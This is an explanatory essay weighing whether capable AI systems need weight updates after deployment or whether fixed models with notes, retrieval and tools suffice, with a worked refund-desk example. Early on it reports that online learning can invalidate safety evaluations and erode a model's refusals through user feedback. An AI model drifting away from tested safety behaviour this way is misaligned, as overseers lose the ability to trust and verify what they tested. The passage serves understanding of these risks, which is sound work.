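# Does a highly capable AI system need to keep training after deployment, or are tools and memory around a fixed model enough?

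## What it means for a deployed model to keep learning

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on text until it can answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network influences the others, and the model's responses depend on these weights. Most commercial models stop training before release. Anything the product seems to learn later is stored outside the network, in the conversation itself, in a file of notes, or in a database that the model can search.

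Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, wherever the system stores what it has learned. Online learning is the form in which a deployed model's weights keep changing in response to that experience. Researchers disagree about whether a highly capable AI system needs online learning. In Transformer's news feature *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls the lack of continual learning in language models a "huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agrees. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from the way humans learn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks language models would have a transformational impact even if they never gained continual learning. Patel and Mowshowitz could both be right, since a system can transform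 an economy and still fall short of general intelligence. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "learning", "necessary" and "capable".

### How training works and why it stops

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model. They may train it further on a chosen set of examples, which is one kind of fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model on new data), or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Finally, they build a product around the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models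 with a chat interface, web access and other software. The program that calls the model, gives it tools and manages its notes and memory is the scaffold.

Developers normally freeze a model's weights at release, making it a fixed model, partly so that their safety tests stay valid. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that a safety test is valid only as long as the deployed model is the one that was tested. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is stored in the same weights as its other abilities. If users often push back on refusals and most of them have honest purposes, a model that learns from their satisfaction would drift towards saying yes, even without a deliberate attack. Transformer notes that bad actors could also easily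 teach a model to be racist if every piece of feedback changed its weights. New training also tends to damage old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* adds that updating the weights often, or differently for each user, is expensive and technically awkward.

### What disappears when a session ends

A model with fixed weights can still adapt temporarily to examples or information in its context window. The context window is everything the model can take into account at one time, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. This kind of adaptation is called in-context learning.

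In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues model a system's output as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where x is the current input and z is the system's internal state, which includes earlier messages, stored memories and weights. In a wholly frozen system z never changes, so the same question always gets the same distribution of answers. In-context learning lets z change from turn to turn, but z resets when the session ends.

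Suppose a retailer uses a language model as a customer-service agent. The written policy allows returns within thirty days of purchase, so the agent turns down a customer on day 34, and a supervisor overrules it. The same thing happens twice more that afternoon. In all three cases the parcel arrived late, and the supervisors count the thirty days from delivery, a practice no document mentions. With the three overrulings in its context window, the agent handles the next such customer correctly. But the next morning it starts a new session with only the written policy, and it refuses the first customer in the same situation. The retailer may well have the previous day's transcripts on a server, but they don't affect the agent's answers unless something puts them, or a lesson drawn from them, back into its context window.

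### Where the refund rule could be kept

The retailer has at least six places to put the lesson.

| Place | What the refund rule looks like there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The three overrulings, still visible in the running conversation | The end of the session |
| Notes file | A line saying "count the thirty days from delivery", which the scaffold shows the model every morning | Deleting the line |
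| Embedding store | Records of past cases, which a search brings up when a similar request comes in | Deleting the records |
| Scaffold or new tool | A deadline calculator that reads the courier's delivery date | Changing the code |
| LoRA adapter | A small set of added weights that training on the corrected cases adjusts, while the original weights stay as they are | Detaching the adapter |
| Full weights | Slight changes spread through the whole network | Going back to an earlier copy of the model |

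An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that a program can find texts of similar meaning by comparing their lists. Retrieval means searching an external store, with embeddings or another method, and placing the results in the context window. Transformer compares a LoRA adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, useful for amending a recipe but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

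Each place to store what a model learns has drawbacks, and the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) covers most of them. The context window takes in a new fact almost at once, but its contents last only as long as the session, and models use the window less well as it fills. An external store outlasts the session, and its owner can correct or delete a single record. But as the store grows, the relevant record can rank too low in a search to reach the model, which the survey calls functional forgetting. A lesson in the weights is available without a search whenever the model runs, and it may apply beyond the case that taught it. But writing to the weights takes computation and suitable training data, and once a lesson has spread through a network, it is hard to find, date or remove. If the supervisors change their minds about late parcels, the notes file needs one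 edit. Removing the old lesson from the weights by restoring an earlier full copy would also discard whatever else the model had learned since.

Researchers don't all classify learning the same way. Pacchiardi and colleagues separate in-context, storage-based and parameter-based learning, and they count changes to an agent's own architecture as parameter-based, along with weight changes. An agent that rewrote its own scaffold could therefore count as parameter-based even if its weights stayed the same. When the question is whether the weights have to change, that agent belongs with the fixed models.

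A system can also learn in more than one of these places. Another survey, *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), describes capability moving in recent years from the weights to external memory and then to the context window. In *Position*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue that capability should also move back into the weights. Their system would store new experience quickly in a long-term memory and periodically distil it into the weights. In the shop, the system would save a note today and train on it next month.

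### Online learning, periodic fine-tuning and new releases

That monthly training run is periodic fine-tuning, in which the developer collects a batch of corrections, trains on them, tests the result and swaps it in. In strict online learning, a supervisor's correction changes the weights while the agent is still at work. A new model release may start from a fresh pre-training run, and it will include the refund rule only if someone put the right data in the training set.

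The terminology is inconsistent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers often keep models current through "continual fine-tuning", meaning successive rounds of training. An essay titled *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* uses "continual midtraining" for folding records of successful work into a model that is released monthly, and denies that this is continual learning. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise exclude new versions and one-off fine-tuning by users, because a model updated in these ways doesn't adapt continuously and on its own.

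The speed of updating is a matter of degree, though. Lawfare reports that Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant, updates its Tab model several times a day. That is far closer to online learning than to an annual release, even if the weights don't change between updates. According to the same article, no AI lab had yet released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use in the way a brain does. How fast updates need to be depends on the work. Monthly updates are fast enough for a rule that changes once a year, particularly if a note gives the model the new rule in the meantime. But a training run in three weeks doesn't help an agent that has to build this afternoon on what it worked out this morning. The disagreement is over whether weights have to change at the pace of the work itself, since hardly anyone doubts that developers will keep releasing better models.

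### Three readings of "necessary"

Someone who says that online learning is necessary may mean that no fixed model could be highly capable, even in principle, whatever its size, tools or memory capacity. Establishing this would take a mathematical proof or a very general argument, and a single highly capable system with a fixed model would disprove it.

A more modest claim is that a suitable fixed model might exist in theory, but nobody could build it with the data, chips and context windows available. Experiments can provide direct evidence for or against this claim, and the answer can change from one year to the next.

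Or the claim may be that a fixed model with good notes can do the work but will lose to a competitor whose weights are updated, because it costs more, runs slower or makes more mistakes. The refund agent could sensibly reread every past case before answering a customer if there were only forty. If there were ten million, some elaborate way of dividing up the reading may still make this possible in principle, but the retailer would buy a different system.

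People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. If weight updates beat notes by ten points on a benchmark, that is some evidence that a fixed model with notes is less competitive, but very little evidence that it can't do the job. A proof that a fixed model with unlimited memory can carry out any computation doesn't settle whether fixed models are enough in practice. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that continual learning matters a great deal, but calls it "not obviously a necessary feature" for any particular goal, because a language model can reach new insights in a domain even if a mathematician may learn that domain more efficiently.

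### What "highly capable" could mean

At the lowest of three levels, a highly capable system performs like an expert on set tasks, where everything it needs is either in its training or in the question. Fixed models already do this in many subjects, so this level does not require online learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that leading systems match or exceed experts on standardised evaluations, from undergraduate law and chemistry examinations to graduate-level science questions, although it warns that such tests often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

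Doing a whole job for months is different. The refund agent would have to learn dozens of unwritten rules, notice when one no longer applies, remember what it promised to whom, and be better at the work in June than in January. Much of what it would need to know did not exist when its training ended.

Founding a new field requires even more, because the founder has to form concepts that appear in no textbook, become fluent in them, and use them to form further ones, perhaps for years. A fixed model could be adequate for the refund desk but not for this work, so an argument about one level doesn't automatically apply to the next.

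### Intuition and transfer in testable terms

Much of the case for changing a deployed model's weights rests on the concept of intuition, which must be defined before anyone can test for it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by Kahneman and Klein, starts from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as the recognition of patterns stored in memory. By one estimate it cites, chess masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. Commanders at a fire usually think of a single course of action, imagine carrying it out, and go ahead if they expect it to work. They rarely compare options. For an experimenter, intuition can be defined as fast, good judgement that nobody has put into words. The definition includes "good" because people also feel sure of bad hunches. Kahneman and Klein conclude that feeling sure is no guide to accuracy, and that skilled intuition requires an environment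 with regularities and enough opportunity to learn them.

At least some intuition that has never been spelled out can be written into a notes file, once someone has done the work of putting it into words. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but who at first could not say how. Interviewers took them through particular cases and drew out a list of cues. Some had never appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. A training programme then taught the cues to new nurses.

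A natural way to test a language model's intuition is to forbid written reasoning before the answer. Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models this way in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and found that GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. Fixed models therefore have intuition in this testable sense, and they got it in training. Whether they can gain more on the job is an open question, for example whether the refund agent can tell at a glance which claims for damaged goods are false after handling ten thousand of them. The definition doesn't specify where the experience must be stored, so a fixed model that judges quickly and well with a few well-chosen past cases in its context window would count as having intuition.

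The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) defines transfer as the ability to extend what one has learned in one context to new contexts. A classic experiment shows why remembering is not enough. Two groups of children practised throwing darts at a target 12 inches under water, and one group also heard an explanation of how water bends light. Both groups did equally well. When the experimenters moved the target to a depth of 4 inches, the children who had heard the explanation did much better. Experience can also hurt performance on new problems. Adults who had just solved five water-measuring puzzles by a roundabout method kept using it 74 percent of the time on new puzzles with an easy solution, while people without that practice never used that method.

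*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* separates three tests of increasing difficulty. At the refund desk, the easiest would be a near-duplicate, such as another kettle that arrived late. The next would be an unseen variant, such as a late parcel that the customer paid for with a gift card. The hardest would be a distinct task with the same underlying structure, such as a warranty that runs for twelve months "from purchase". An agent that understood the point about customers waiting for delivery would at least ask a supervisor which date counts. Negative transfer would be applying the delivery date to a sale that ends on Sunday regardless of delivery.

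The survey measures how much experience improves performance by comparing the scores of two otherwise identical agents on the same task, one that keeps its accumulated experience and one that has been reset. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines two measures for a series of tasks. Let R(i, k) be the score on task k after learning from the first i tasks. Forward transfer is the average of R(k−1, k) − R(0, k), which measures how much learning from earlier tasks helps with a task the system has not yet trained on. Backward transfer is the average of R(K, k) − R(k, k), where K is the last task, and a negative value means that later learning has damaged earlier skills. Neither measure accounts for how different the tasks were. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of research on people, found nine dimensions along which a new situation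 can differ from the old one, and attributed much of the field's confusion to studies that did not specify which dimensions they had varied.

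## The case that a fixed model with tools is enough

The refund agent can handle a late parcel correctly without any change to its weights if the right note is in its context window when the customer writes in. People who think fixed models are enough expect scaffolds, which are mostly simple, to supply the right notes for nearly everything a worker learns on the job. They expect new releases to do the rest by making the model itself more capable.

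### How a search finds a note

A program that searches by meaning prepares its documents in advance. It splits them into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because a whole manual covers too many subjects for one embedding to represent well. A separate neural network turns each passage into an embedding, which the program saves with the passage. When a customer writes, the same network embeds the message. The program ranks the stored passages by how close their embeddings are to the message's, then copies the closest few into the context window for the model to read.

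The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query q and a note n,

cos(q, n) = (q · n) / (|q| |n|)

The dot product on top multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the lengths of the lists makes the score depend only on their direction. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, most with no obvious meaning. Suppose for simplicity that there are only two, where the first measures how much a text concerns faulty goods and the second measures how much it concerns delivery. A customer reports that a kettle arrived broken, and the message gets the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The store holds three notes.

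| Note | Embedding | Similarity to (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty claims need a photo of the serial number | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80 |
| If goods arrive broken, ask the courier for the delivery photo | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 |
| For late parcels, count the thirty days from delivery | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 |

All the lists have length 1, so the division changes nothing. The note about broken goods comes first, as it should.

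A second customer writes that her kettle arrived three weeks late and has just stopped working. Its twelve-month warranty ran out last Tuesday if the months run from purchase. Her message is also mostly about a fault and partly about a delivery, so suppose it gets the same embedding as the first customer's message, and therefore the same scores. This time the useful note is the one about late parcels, because only that note might prompt the agent to ask which date the warranty runs from. But that note ranks last, at 0.60, so the agent never sees it if the scaffold passes on only the top two.

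A better note would have avoided this, such as "When a time limit runs from purchase and the goods came late, ask which date counts." This note concerns faults and deliveries about equally, and an embedding of (0.7, 0.7) would give it a score of 0.99 and rank it first. The agent could also search again in more abstract terms. Either way, the model has to identify the general point before the search can help. Embeddings of a given size also have proven limits on what they can retrieve, however good the wording.

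Retrieval also tends to be all or nothing. After OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory of past conversations in April 2025, a commenter on Seth Herd's *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) collected clues about how it worked. Users found that the model either knew a detail from another session or didn't, and that it drew on only a few sessions at a time. The commenter concluded that ChatGPT was searching old conversations and adding a written summary of the user, because fine-tuning would have left a vaguer memory of all the sessions.

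### Shortening a long record

On long jobs, the record of the work can outgrow the context window. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, demonstrates the problem with an agent that compares organisms used in ageing research. The agent reads eight documents of about 41,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each. Left unmanaged, its context grew to 335,279 tokens, 96 percent of which was text from documents it had opened. Processing that much text costs money at every step, and models recall details less reliably as the window fills.

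In a second run the scaffold used compaction, triggered at 180,000 tokens. The model wrote a summary of 2,783 tokens, less than a hundredth of what it replaced, and the agent then finished its comparison. Isabella He searched the summary for six facts. It contained the three that were central to the task, such as which vertebrate used in this research has the shortest life, but none of the three obscure figures from the appendix tables. This was a single run, and the facts were picked because they seemed likely to survive or likely to vanish, so the scores don't measure how much compaction loses in general. They do illustrate that a model summarises for the current task and drops whatever looks unimportant at the time.

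Because the agent can reopen documents, the guide also describes a lighter method that deletes the contents of old files from the window but keeps the record that the agent opened them. A refund agent doesn't have this option when the details it needs came from a telephone call that nobody recorded.

### A short index to longer files

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts each session with an empty context window and a set of notes. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes an index with one line per memory and a separate file for each memory's details. The scaffold loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is less, and the model opens the detailed files when it needs them. The model also decides what to record.

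At the refund desk, one line of the index might read "late parcels: how to count deadlines", and the file behind it could describe all three overrulings at length. An index has an advantage over ranking by embeddings because the model reads all of it and judges which file bears on the case. It might open the deadlines file even for a warranty claim that shares few words with it. But the index has to stay short, because anything past the limit is missing from the next session. Anthropic also warns that the model treats its notes as context and may not follow them.

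### The argument of *Prosaic Continual Learning*

The online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) makes a general case for this design. It assumes that nobody finds a good way to update a deployed model's weights. A day's or even a month's work is very little data for fine-tuning, and attempts to train on it tend to cause catastrophic forgetting or change almost nothing. Instead, when the model finishes a task, it writes a few short memories, which stay in its context window from then on, and full documentation on disk, which it can consult. The author is fairly confident that this can replace weight updates "for most practical purposes".

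The essay estimates how long the memories would take to fill the window, with numbers that the author admits to making up:

- A window of 1,000,000 tokens, less 500,000 for the task in hand, leaves 500,000 for memories.
- Ten tasks a day at 1,000 tokens of new memories each add 10,000 tokens a day.
- 500,000 / 10,000 = 50 days.

By then, the author supposes, the developer will have released a better model. That model would take over the notes in compressed form and perhaps have a longer context window, leaving room for another 50 days. The author considers 10,000 tokens a day a bad case because most memories could point to documentation. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

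The second 50 days are harder to fit than the first. If the new model halves the old notes but has the same size window, it frees 250,000 tokens, enough for only 25 days. Fitting all 50 would take a longer window, much better compression or fewer new memories each day. An agent near the limit would also start every task by reading half a million tokens of old lessons, with the cost and loss of recall that Isabella He describes. Claude Code's designers chose a far smaller limit of 25 kilobytes. That is about 6,000 tokens, at roughly four characters to a token, and the essay's agent would fill it before the end of its first day. An agent with that limit has to reach most of its notes through pointers, so whether it follows the right pointer matters more than how many days of notes fit.

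The author concedes that notes don't work very well yet and blames the models. To write a good note, a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not, and guess how that copy will react to the wording. Models also have to learn when to ignore a note. In the author's trials, Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about apples, while Claude ignored it.

The proposed remedy is to train for the skill with reinforcement learning. After a task, the model writes its notes. New copies of the model then attempt further tasks with those notes in hand, and the training algorithm scores the notes by how well the copies do. In simplified form, the reward in *Prosaic Continual Learning* is

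reward = f(scores of the new copies) − g(length of the memories, size of the context window)

The length penalty stops the model from copying everything into its notes. About 89 percent of the further tasks would be similar to the original, 10 percent dissimilar and 1 percent identical, though the author calls these proportions a random stab. For a refund agent, a similar task is another return. A dissimilar one might be helping a customer write a birthday message, in which case the agent should ignore its refund notes.

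This training would change weights, but only before release, and it would teach the model the general skill of taking notes. The author had not tried it. Its success would depend heavily on which tasks count as similar. If they were all about late kettles, the model would learn to write notes that help with late kettles. To get notes that also help with the warranty claim, the developer would have to include pairs of tasks that share a structure but differ in wording. The length penalty could also push models towards notes too dense for people to read.

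### What new releases supply

*Prosaic Continual Learning* distinguishes having the right information from being more intelligent, meaning able to do more with less information or to work out new things. Notes supply information, but greater intelligence comes only with the next model. The paper compares this to how human adults keep gathering knowledge while their capacity for abstract reasoning declines from early adulthood. Any large gain in human intelligence has to wait for evolution, while the next generation of models arrives within months.

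This division of labour has some practical advantages. A new model can use the old notes immediately, whereas weights tuned for one retailer would need retraining at every release. The provider can serve thousands of customers from one shared copy of the model, and the retailer's private data can stay out of training runs. A commenter on the essay pointed out that if people publish their documentation, the next model may absorb it in pre-training and need fewer notes. That could work for a public website's documentation, but not for a shop's unwritten refund practice.

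The division works better for handling refunds than for founding a new field, because between releases the agent in the essay builds up a larger library but gets no better at using it. The author notes that daily or hourly releases would remove this drawback, but the developer would then be training on recent experience almost continuously, which is close to what advocates of continued training want.

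### How much experience fits in a context window

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Patel asked Amodei, the head of Anthropic, when a model would be able to learn what his video editors pick up in their first six months. Amodei answered that it would study the earlier interviews, the history of edits and the reactions online, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He compared learning in the context window to human learning on the job, but called it "a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning, because a person would need days or weeks to read that much.

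The research group Epoch AI (2025) estimated that the same million tokens would cover half an hour of experience, assuming a recording of the worker's screen with two images a second at 250 tokens each. It also considered a text-only record. A person might read 30,000 tokens a day and think another 60,000, assuming six hours of thinking at the speed of speech, which Epoch AI rounds up to 100,000 in total. At that rate, a million tokens would cover ten days.

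| Context window | As screen images | As text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million tokens | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 10 billion tokens | 231 days, day and night | about 270 years |

Amodei's estimate is about right for work that consists of words, as refund decisions mostly do, but not for video editing. An agent that had to learn an editor's judgment from the footage would fill a million-token context window in a morning, unless it could summarize what it saw in text without losing what mattered.

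Amodei considers lengthening context windows an engineering problem. Patel objected that window lengths had hardly changed for about two years and that people saw models get worse on very long inputs. Amodei answered that quality drops when a developer trains a model on short contexts and then sells it with long ones, so the remedy is to train on long contexts and find enough chip memory to serve them. Epoch AI had reported that windows were growing thirtyfold a year. Windows grew about eightfold from the 128,000 tokens that Patel took as his starting point to the million that several models offered by 2025, which is more than he allowed but far less than thirtyfold a year. Models can also fail well before their windows are full. In a test cited by Epoch AI, some models running a simulated vending-machine business began to behave erratically and lost large sums before reaching that limit.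 Long windows can also be expensive. Google DeepMind built a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of ten million tokens but didn't release it because it cost too much to run.

Programming is Amodei's best example. He said engineers at Anthropic rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked there for a year. Patel suggested that code is a special case, because a codebase is already an external memory of the work. Amodei replied that if reading the codebase gives the model what a new employee takes six months to learn, then the context window supplied everything the job required. It is unclear how many other jobs have a similar record. A retailer could create one by having supervisors write down their reason each time they overrule the agent, which they currently have no reason to do.

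Lambert, replying to Patel on his blog Interconnects in 2025, also blamed missing records. Patel had complained that adjusting a model's instructions never makes it improve the way an employee does. Lambert called this "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He knew of nobody who had put all the context of their job into a form that a model could easily read. He expected better tools for this in 2026, and in-context learning that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. He also rejected human learning as the standard, arguing that engineers who want a better airliner don't try to build a bird.

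This would be more convincing if Lambert had tested it. All the writing on his blog came to about 500,000 tokens, by one model's estimate, and would have fitted into an existing context window, but he had never tried putting it in one. He also said that the kind of continual learning he expected might not produce what AI leaders call superintelligence, and he thought models would have to learn new skills in training for work like new biological research. Amodei thought pre-training and in-context learning together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", but he said he didn't know for sure and that Anthropic was also working on continual learning within a single model.

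### The dispute in 2023

Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, in *AI Timelines* (2023), debated much the same question when context windows were far shorter. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a median estimate of 13 years until AI could do 99 percent of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, estimated 4 years, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch, estimated 40.

Cotra thought in-context learning was "pretty bad" and wasn't improving much. People had been impressed that GPT-3 could translate into French after a couple of examples, but it had already learned English and French in training, and the examples only indicated that the task was translation. She still expected AI to get very far without human-like learning. Training would already have given a model most of what people know about each profession, and its developers could have it reason aloud about the lessons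 of its work and save them in an external memory. *Prosaic Continual Learning* made broadly the same argument a little over two years later.

Kokotajlo asked why in-context learning needed to get much better. Erdil put more weight on transfer. He agreed he would probably shorten his forecast substantially if a system trained on some kinds of video game became decent at an entirely different kind after an hour's play. Cotra leaned towards thinking that transfer that good would not arrive within the decade, but doubted it was needed. She thought developers could train a system on precisely the work they wanted, giving it an instinct for programming like a grizzly bear's instinct for catching salmon.

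Cotra later wrote that her timelines had become much shorter because agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take a few hours. This supports her view that fixed models can do a lot with what they learned in training. It is weaker evidence about learning on the job, since such tasks may require very little of it.

### Deciding what to write down

A memory system can return only what was stored in it, and it's often unclear how useful a lesson will be when it arrives. After the first overruling, the refund agent would reasonably note that a supervisor had made an exception for one customer. It takes two more overrulings to see that the parcels all arrived late, and by then the notes may no longer mention delivery dates.

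The agent could keep everything, since disk space is cheap and *Prosaic Continual Learning* places few limits on documentation. But it would then have to connect three ordinary-looking transcripts among thousands, with no particular reason to go looking. Epoch AI suggests giving models idle time to reread recent work and draw connections. An agent that reread the day's overrulings every night would have a fair chance of noticing the delivery dates. It would have less chance if the three cases were spread over three months, unless it reread all three months.

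People also select what to remember, but they do much of it without deciding to. One commenter on the essay noted that emotion and reward lead people to replay some memories and lose others. The essay's author saw deliberate selection as an advantage for AI, because it draws on the model's general intelligence and so should improve with each release. That is plausible for lessons a clever reader could find in the transcripts, but deliberate selection helps less when the evidence, such as a supervisor's sigh on the telephone, never entered them.

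### Skills that may not fit into words

A commenter on the essay proposed chess as a test. A model can learn the rules from its context window, but the commenter argued that it can't learn to play like the best humans from a similar amount of experience, and that larger models don't seem on course to do so either. The author replied that Claude can already play a newly invented game, though not very well, and that if it wrote down its mistakes and the reasons for them, the next copy would play better. The two were applying different standards, since notes about mistakes could well turn a poor player into a fair one but still leave it far short of mastery.

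Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that a chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. At 50 tokens each, descriptions of them all would take 2.5 to 5 million tokens, which would fit in a ten-million-token window. The bigger obstacles are that somebody would first have to put each pattern into words, and the model would then have to spot the right one on an unfamiliar board, among millions of tokens describing the others.

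Another commenter compared a model's notes to a person's, saying that notes are good for precise work, but people who rely on them too much start to feel forgetful, while an expert simply knows the subject. The author answered that people depend on long-term memory because they can keep only about ten things in mind at once and read about ten words a second. A model that can hold a million tokens and read perhaps 100,000 words a second, the author argued, uses notes in a way closer to remembering. This is a good reply where the difficulty is getting at information, but it doesn't show that reading about a skill, however fast, produces the skill.

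Tools offer another way around the problem. A fixed model that plays chess badly can call a chess program. An agent that can't explain how to spot a false damage claim could take ten thousand past claims with known outcomes, train a small classifier on them, and consult it from then on. The language model would stay fixed and the system would gain a skill that nobody had put into words, but only by training the classifier's weights. Epoch AI mentions another borderline case, in which the developer optimises the numbers that a model computes while reading its context and saves those instead of a text summary. Both methods technically keep the model fixed, but using them means giving up the claim that written notes are enough.

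Neither helps much with the commenter's more practical example, a researcher who becomes fluent in a theory that the project itself is still developing, because there is no existing program to call and no set of cases with known outcomes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* raises the possibility that learning in the weights could form new abstractions in this situation, while notes are limited to the abstractions the model already has.

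Herd compares an agent without memory to a person with severe amnesia, who could follow written instructions in an office but would never learn which errors are common, even in data entry. He expects agents to use a mixture of three methods, each of which he matches to a kind of human memory: managing the context window to working memory, retrieval to memory for events, and fine-tuning to general knowledge and skills. In 2025 he thought all three were good enough for limited use, and that the main obstacle was that agents were bad at directing them.

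Commenting on *Prosaic Continual Learning*, Herd agreed that AI might surpass people without learning in the weights, but he thought the author overestimated how hard such learning would be to add. He described a business fine-tuning its own copy of a model on the skills it needs and filtering out sensitive data. Once the next release has those skills built in, the business can fine-tune on narrower ones. Herd said catastrophic forgetting isn't a problem when a business trains only the skills relevant to its work, but he called the evidence anecdotal, and the discussion contains no source for it, although the author asked for one.

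## The case that learning must change the weights

Herd sees training on the job as a useful addition to notes and retrieval. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that some kinds of expertise can't be built without such training. He thinks human learning can do something that a model with fixed weights can't, however long its context window. He warns readers not to conclude from this, for example, that language models are stupid or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He also leaves open whether someone could build a system around a language model that changes its weights in the right way.

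### Knowledge and information

Byrnes distinguishes information, which lets a system keep track of what is going on, from knowledge, which gives it new ways of thinking about the world. The refund agent lacks information. It already understands purchases, deliveries and deadlines, and it needs one fact about how this shop counts days. Longer context windows, better notes and better searches all help supply missing information. Byrnes thinks the debate about continual learning has concentrated on this problem and overlooked the harder one of building new knowledge.

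One example Byrnes gives of real learning is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which starts with random weights and becomes an expert by playing against itself. It has one procedure for choosing the next move and another for permanently changing its weights so that later moves will be better. Each improvement builds on earlier ones, and nobody has to show the program good play. Byrnes makes the same point about people, who invented language, mathematics and science without anyone to teach them.

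Byrnes argues that no system of notes could give a 15-year-old what she would gain from twenty years of work in a field, and that no context window could turn GPT-2, a language model from 2019, into GPT-5. Both examples are persuasive, but they start from a weak learner. A current model has already read more about most professions than any 35-year-old has, so a fairer comparison would be between an expert and the same expert ten years later. Nobody has measured how much of the expert's later improvement good notes could provide, so Byrnes's premise rests on intuition here.

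### The library of unwritten textbooks

One reader objected that a fixed model with a database can keep recording, retrieving and using new facts. The database might eventually hold the equivalent of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet, and it seems arbitrary to deny that such a system has learned.

Byrnes answered with the example of Grog, an adult from 30,000 BC who receives a searchable library of a thousand textbooks and has to design a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Grog looks up the safety limit for a laser pulse, but he doesn't know what a laser or a nanosecond is. Looking those up leads him to more words he doesn't know. He would need years of study before the library was any use to him, and that study would change his brain.

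The reader replied that language models, unlike Grog, already understand lasers, and that textbooks are organised explanations, not lists of facts. Byrnes agreed that models understand today's subjects, but argued that an engineer who woke up in 2100 with a database about sciences that don't exist today would be as helpless as Grog.

This narrows the disagreement to fields whose basic concepts are new to the model. In established fields, stored notes can build on what the model learned in training. The objection also depends on someone writing the thousand textbooks. If the system has to write them itself, it must first form the concepts they explain, and a database does not help with that.

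### A model that has never seen linear algebra

As a test, Byrnes proposes training a language model on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model would fail at tricky questions the books don't directly answer and couldn't develop the subject further.

His reason is that these models read text through a fixed stack of layers. To produce each token, a model runs the text through the whole stack in what is called a forward pass, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. If a chain of new ideas like this is too long for the stack, the model can't reach the end of it in one pass. An ordinary model can handle linear algebra because the early ideas are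 already in its weights, and a student can follow the later chapters because her brain has changed by the time she reaches them.

Another participant in the discussion objected that a model can also write as it reads. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation that suits it, and use that explanation in every later pass. Its early layers could pick up the concept quickly from the explanation, leaving the later layers free to build on it. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write such explanations and to detect when one isn't helping. Byrnes replied that the notes, like the textbooks, are text that the model has to make sense of from scratch on every pass, with the same weights as before. He doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model new to the subject.

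The other participant agreed that today's models would fail the test but thought a good enough text might exist for a near-future model. That person also doubted that the test matters much for automating AI research, where statistics, optimisation and machine learning already have well-developed concepts and plenty of unfinished work.

When Byrnes made this prediction, nobody had run the experiment. It would be expensive, since linear algebra is used in physics, statistics, computer graphics and most of machine learning. A cheaper version could use an invented subject in which each definition depends on the one before. If Byrnes is right, a fixed model's scores should fall sharply as the chain of definitions gets longer, even when the model has plenty of room to write.

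Meanwhile, he relies on indirect evidence. Developers spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which suggests to him that models need to be trained on a concept before they can use it well. Some people doing very original work find that models fall back on familiar ideas, and models are more likely to fail in unusual private codebases than on common tasks. These observations fit his theory, but they could also be explained by models merely being unreliable with long, complicated inputs. He also wrote before AI systems produced most of their 2026 mathematical results, so his remark that models hadn't come up with useful new mathematical concepts needs checking against those results.

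### A hundred years in a sealed data centre

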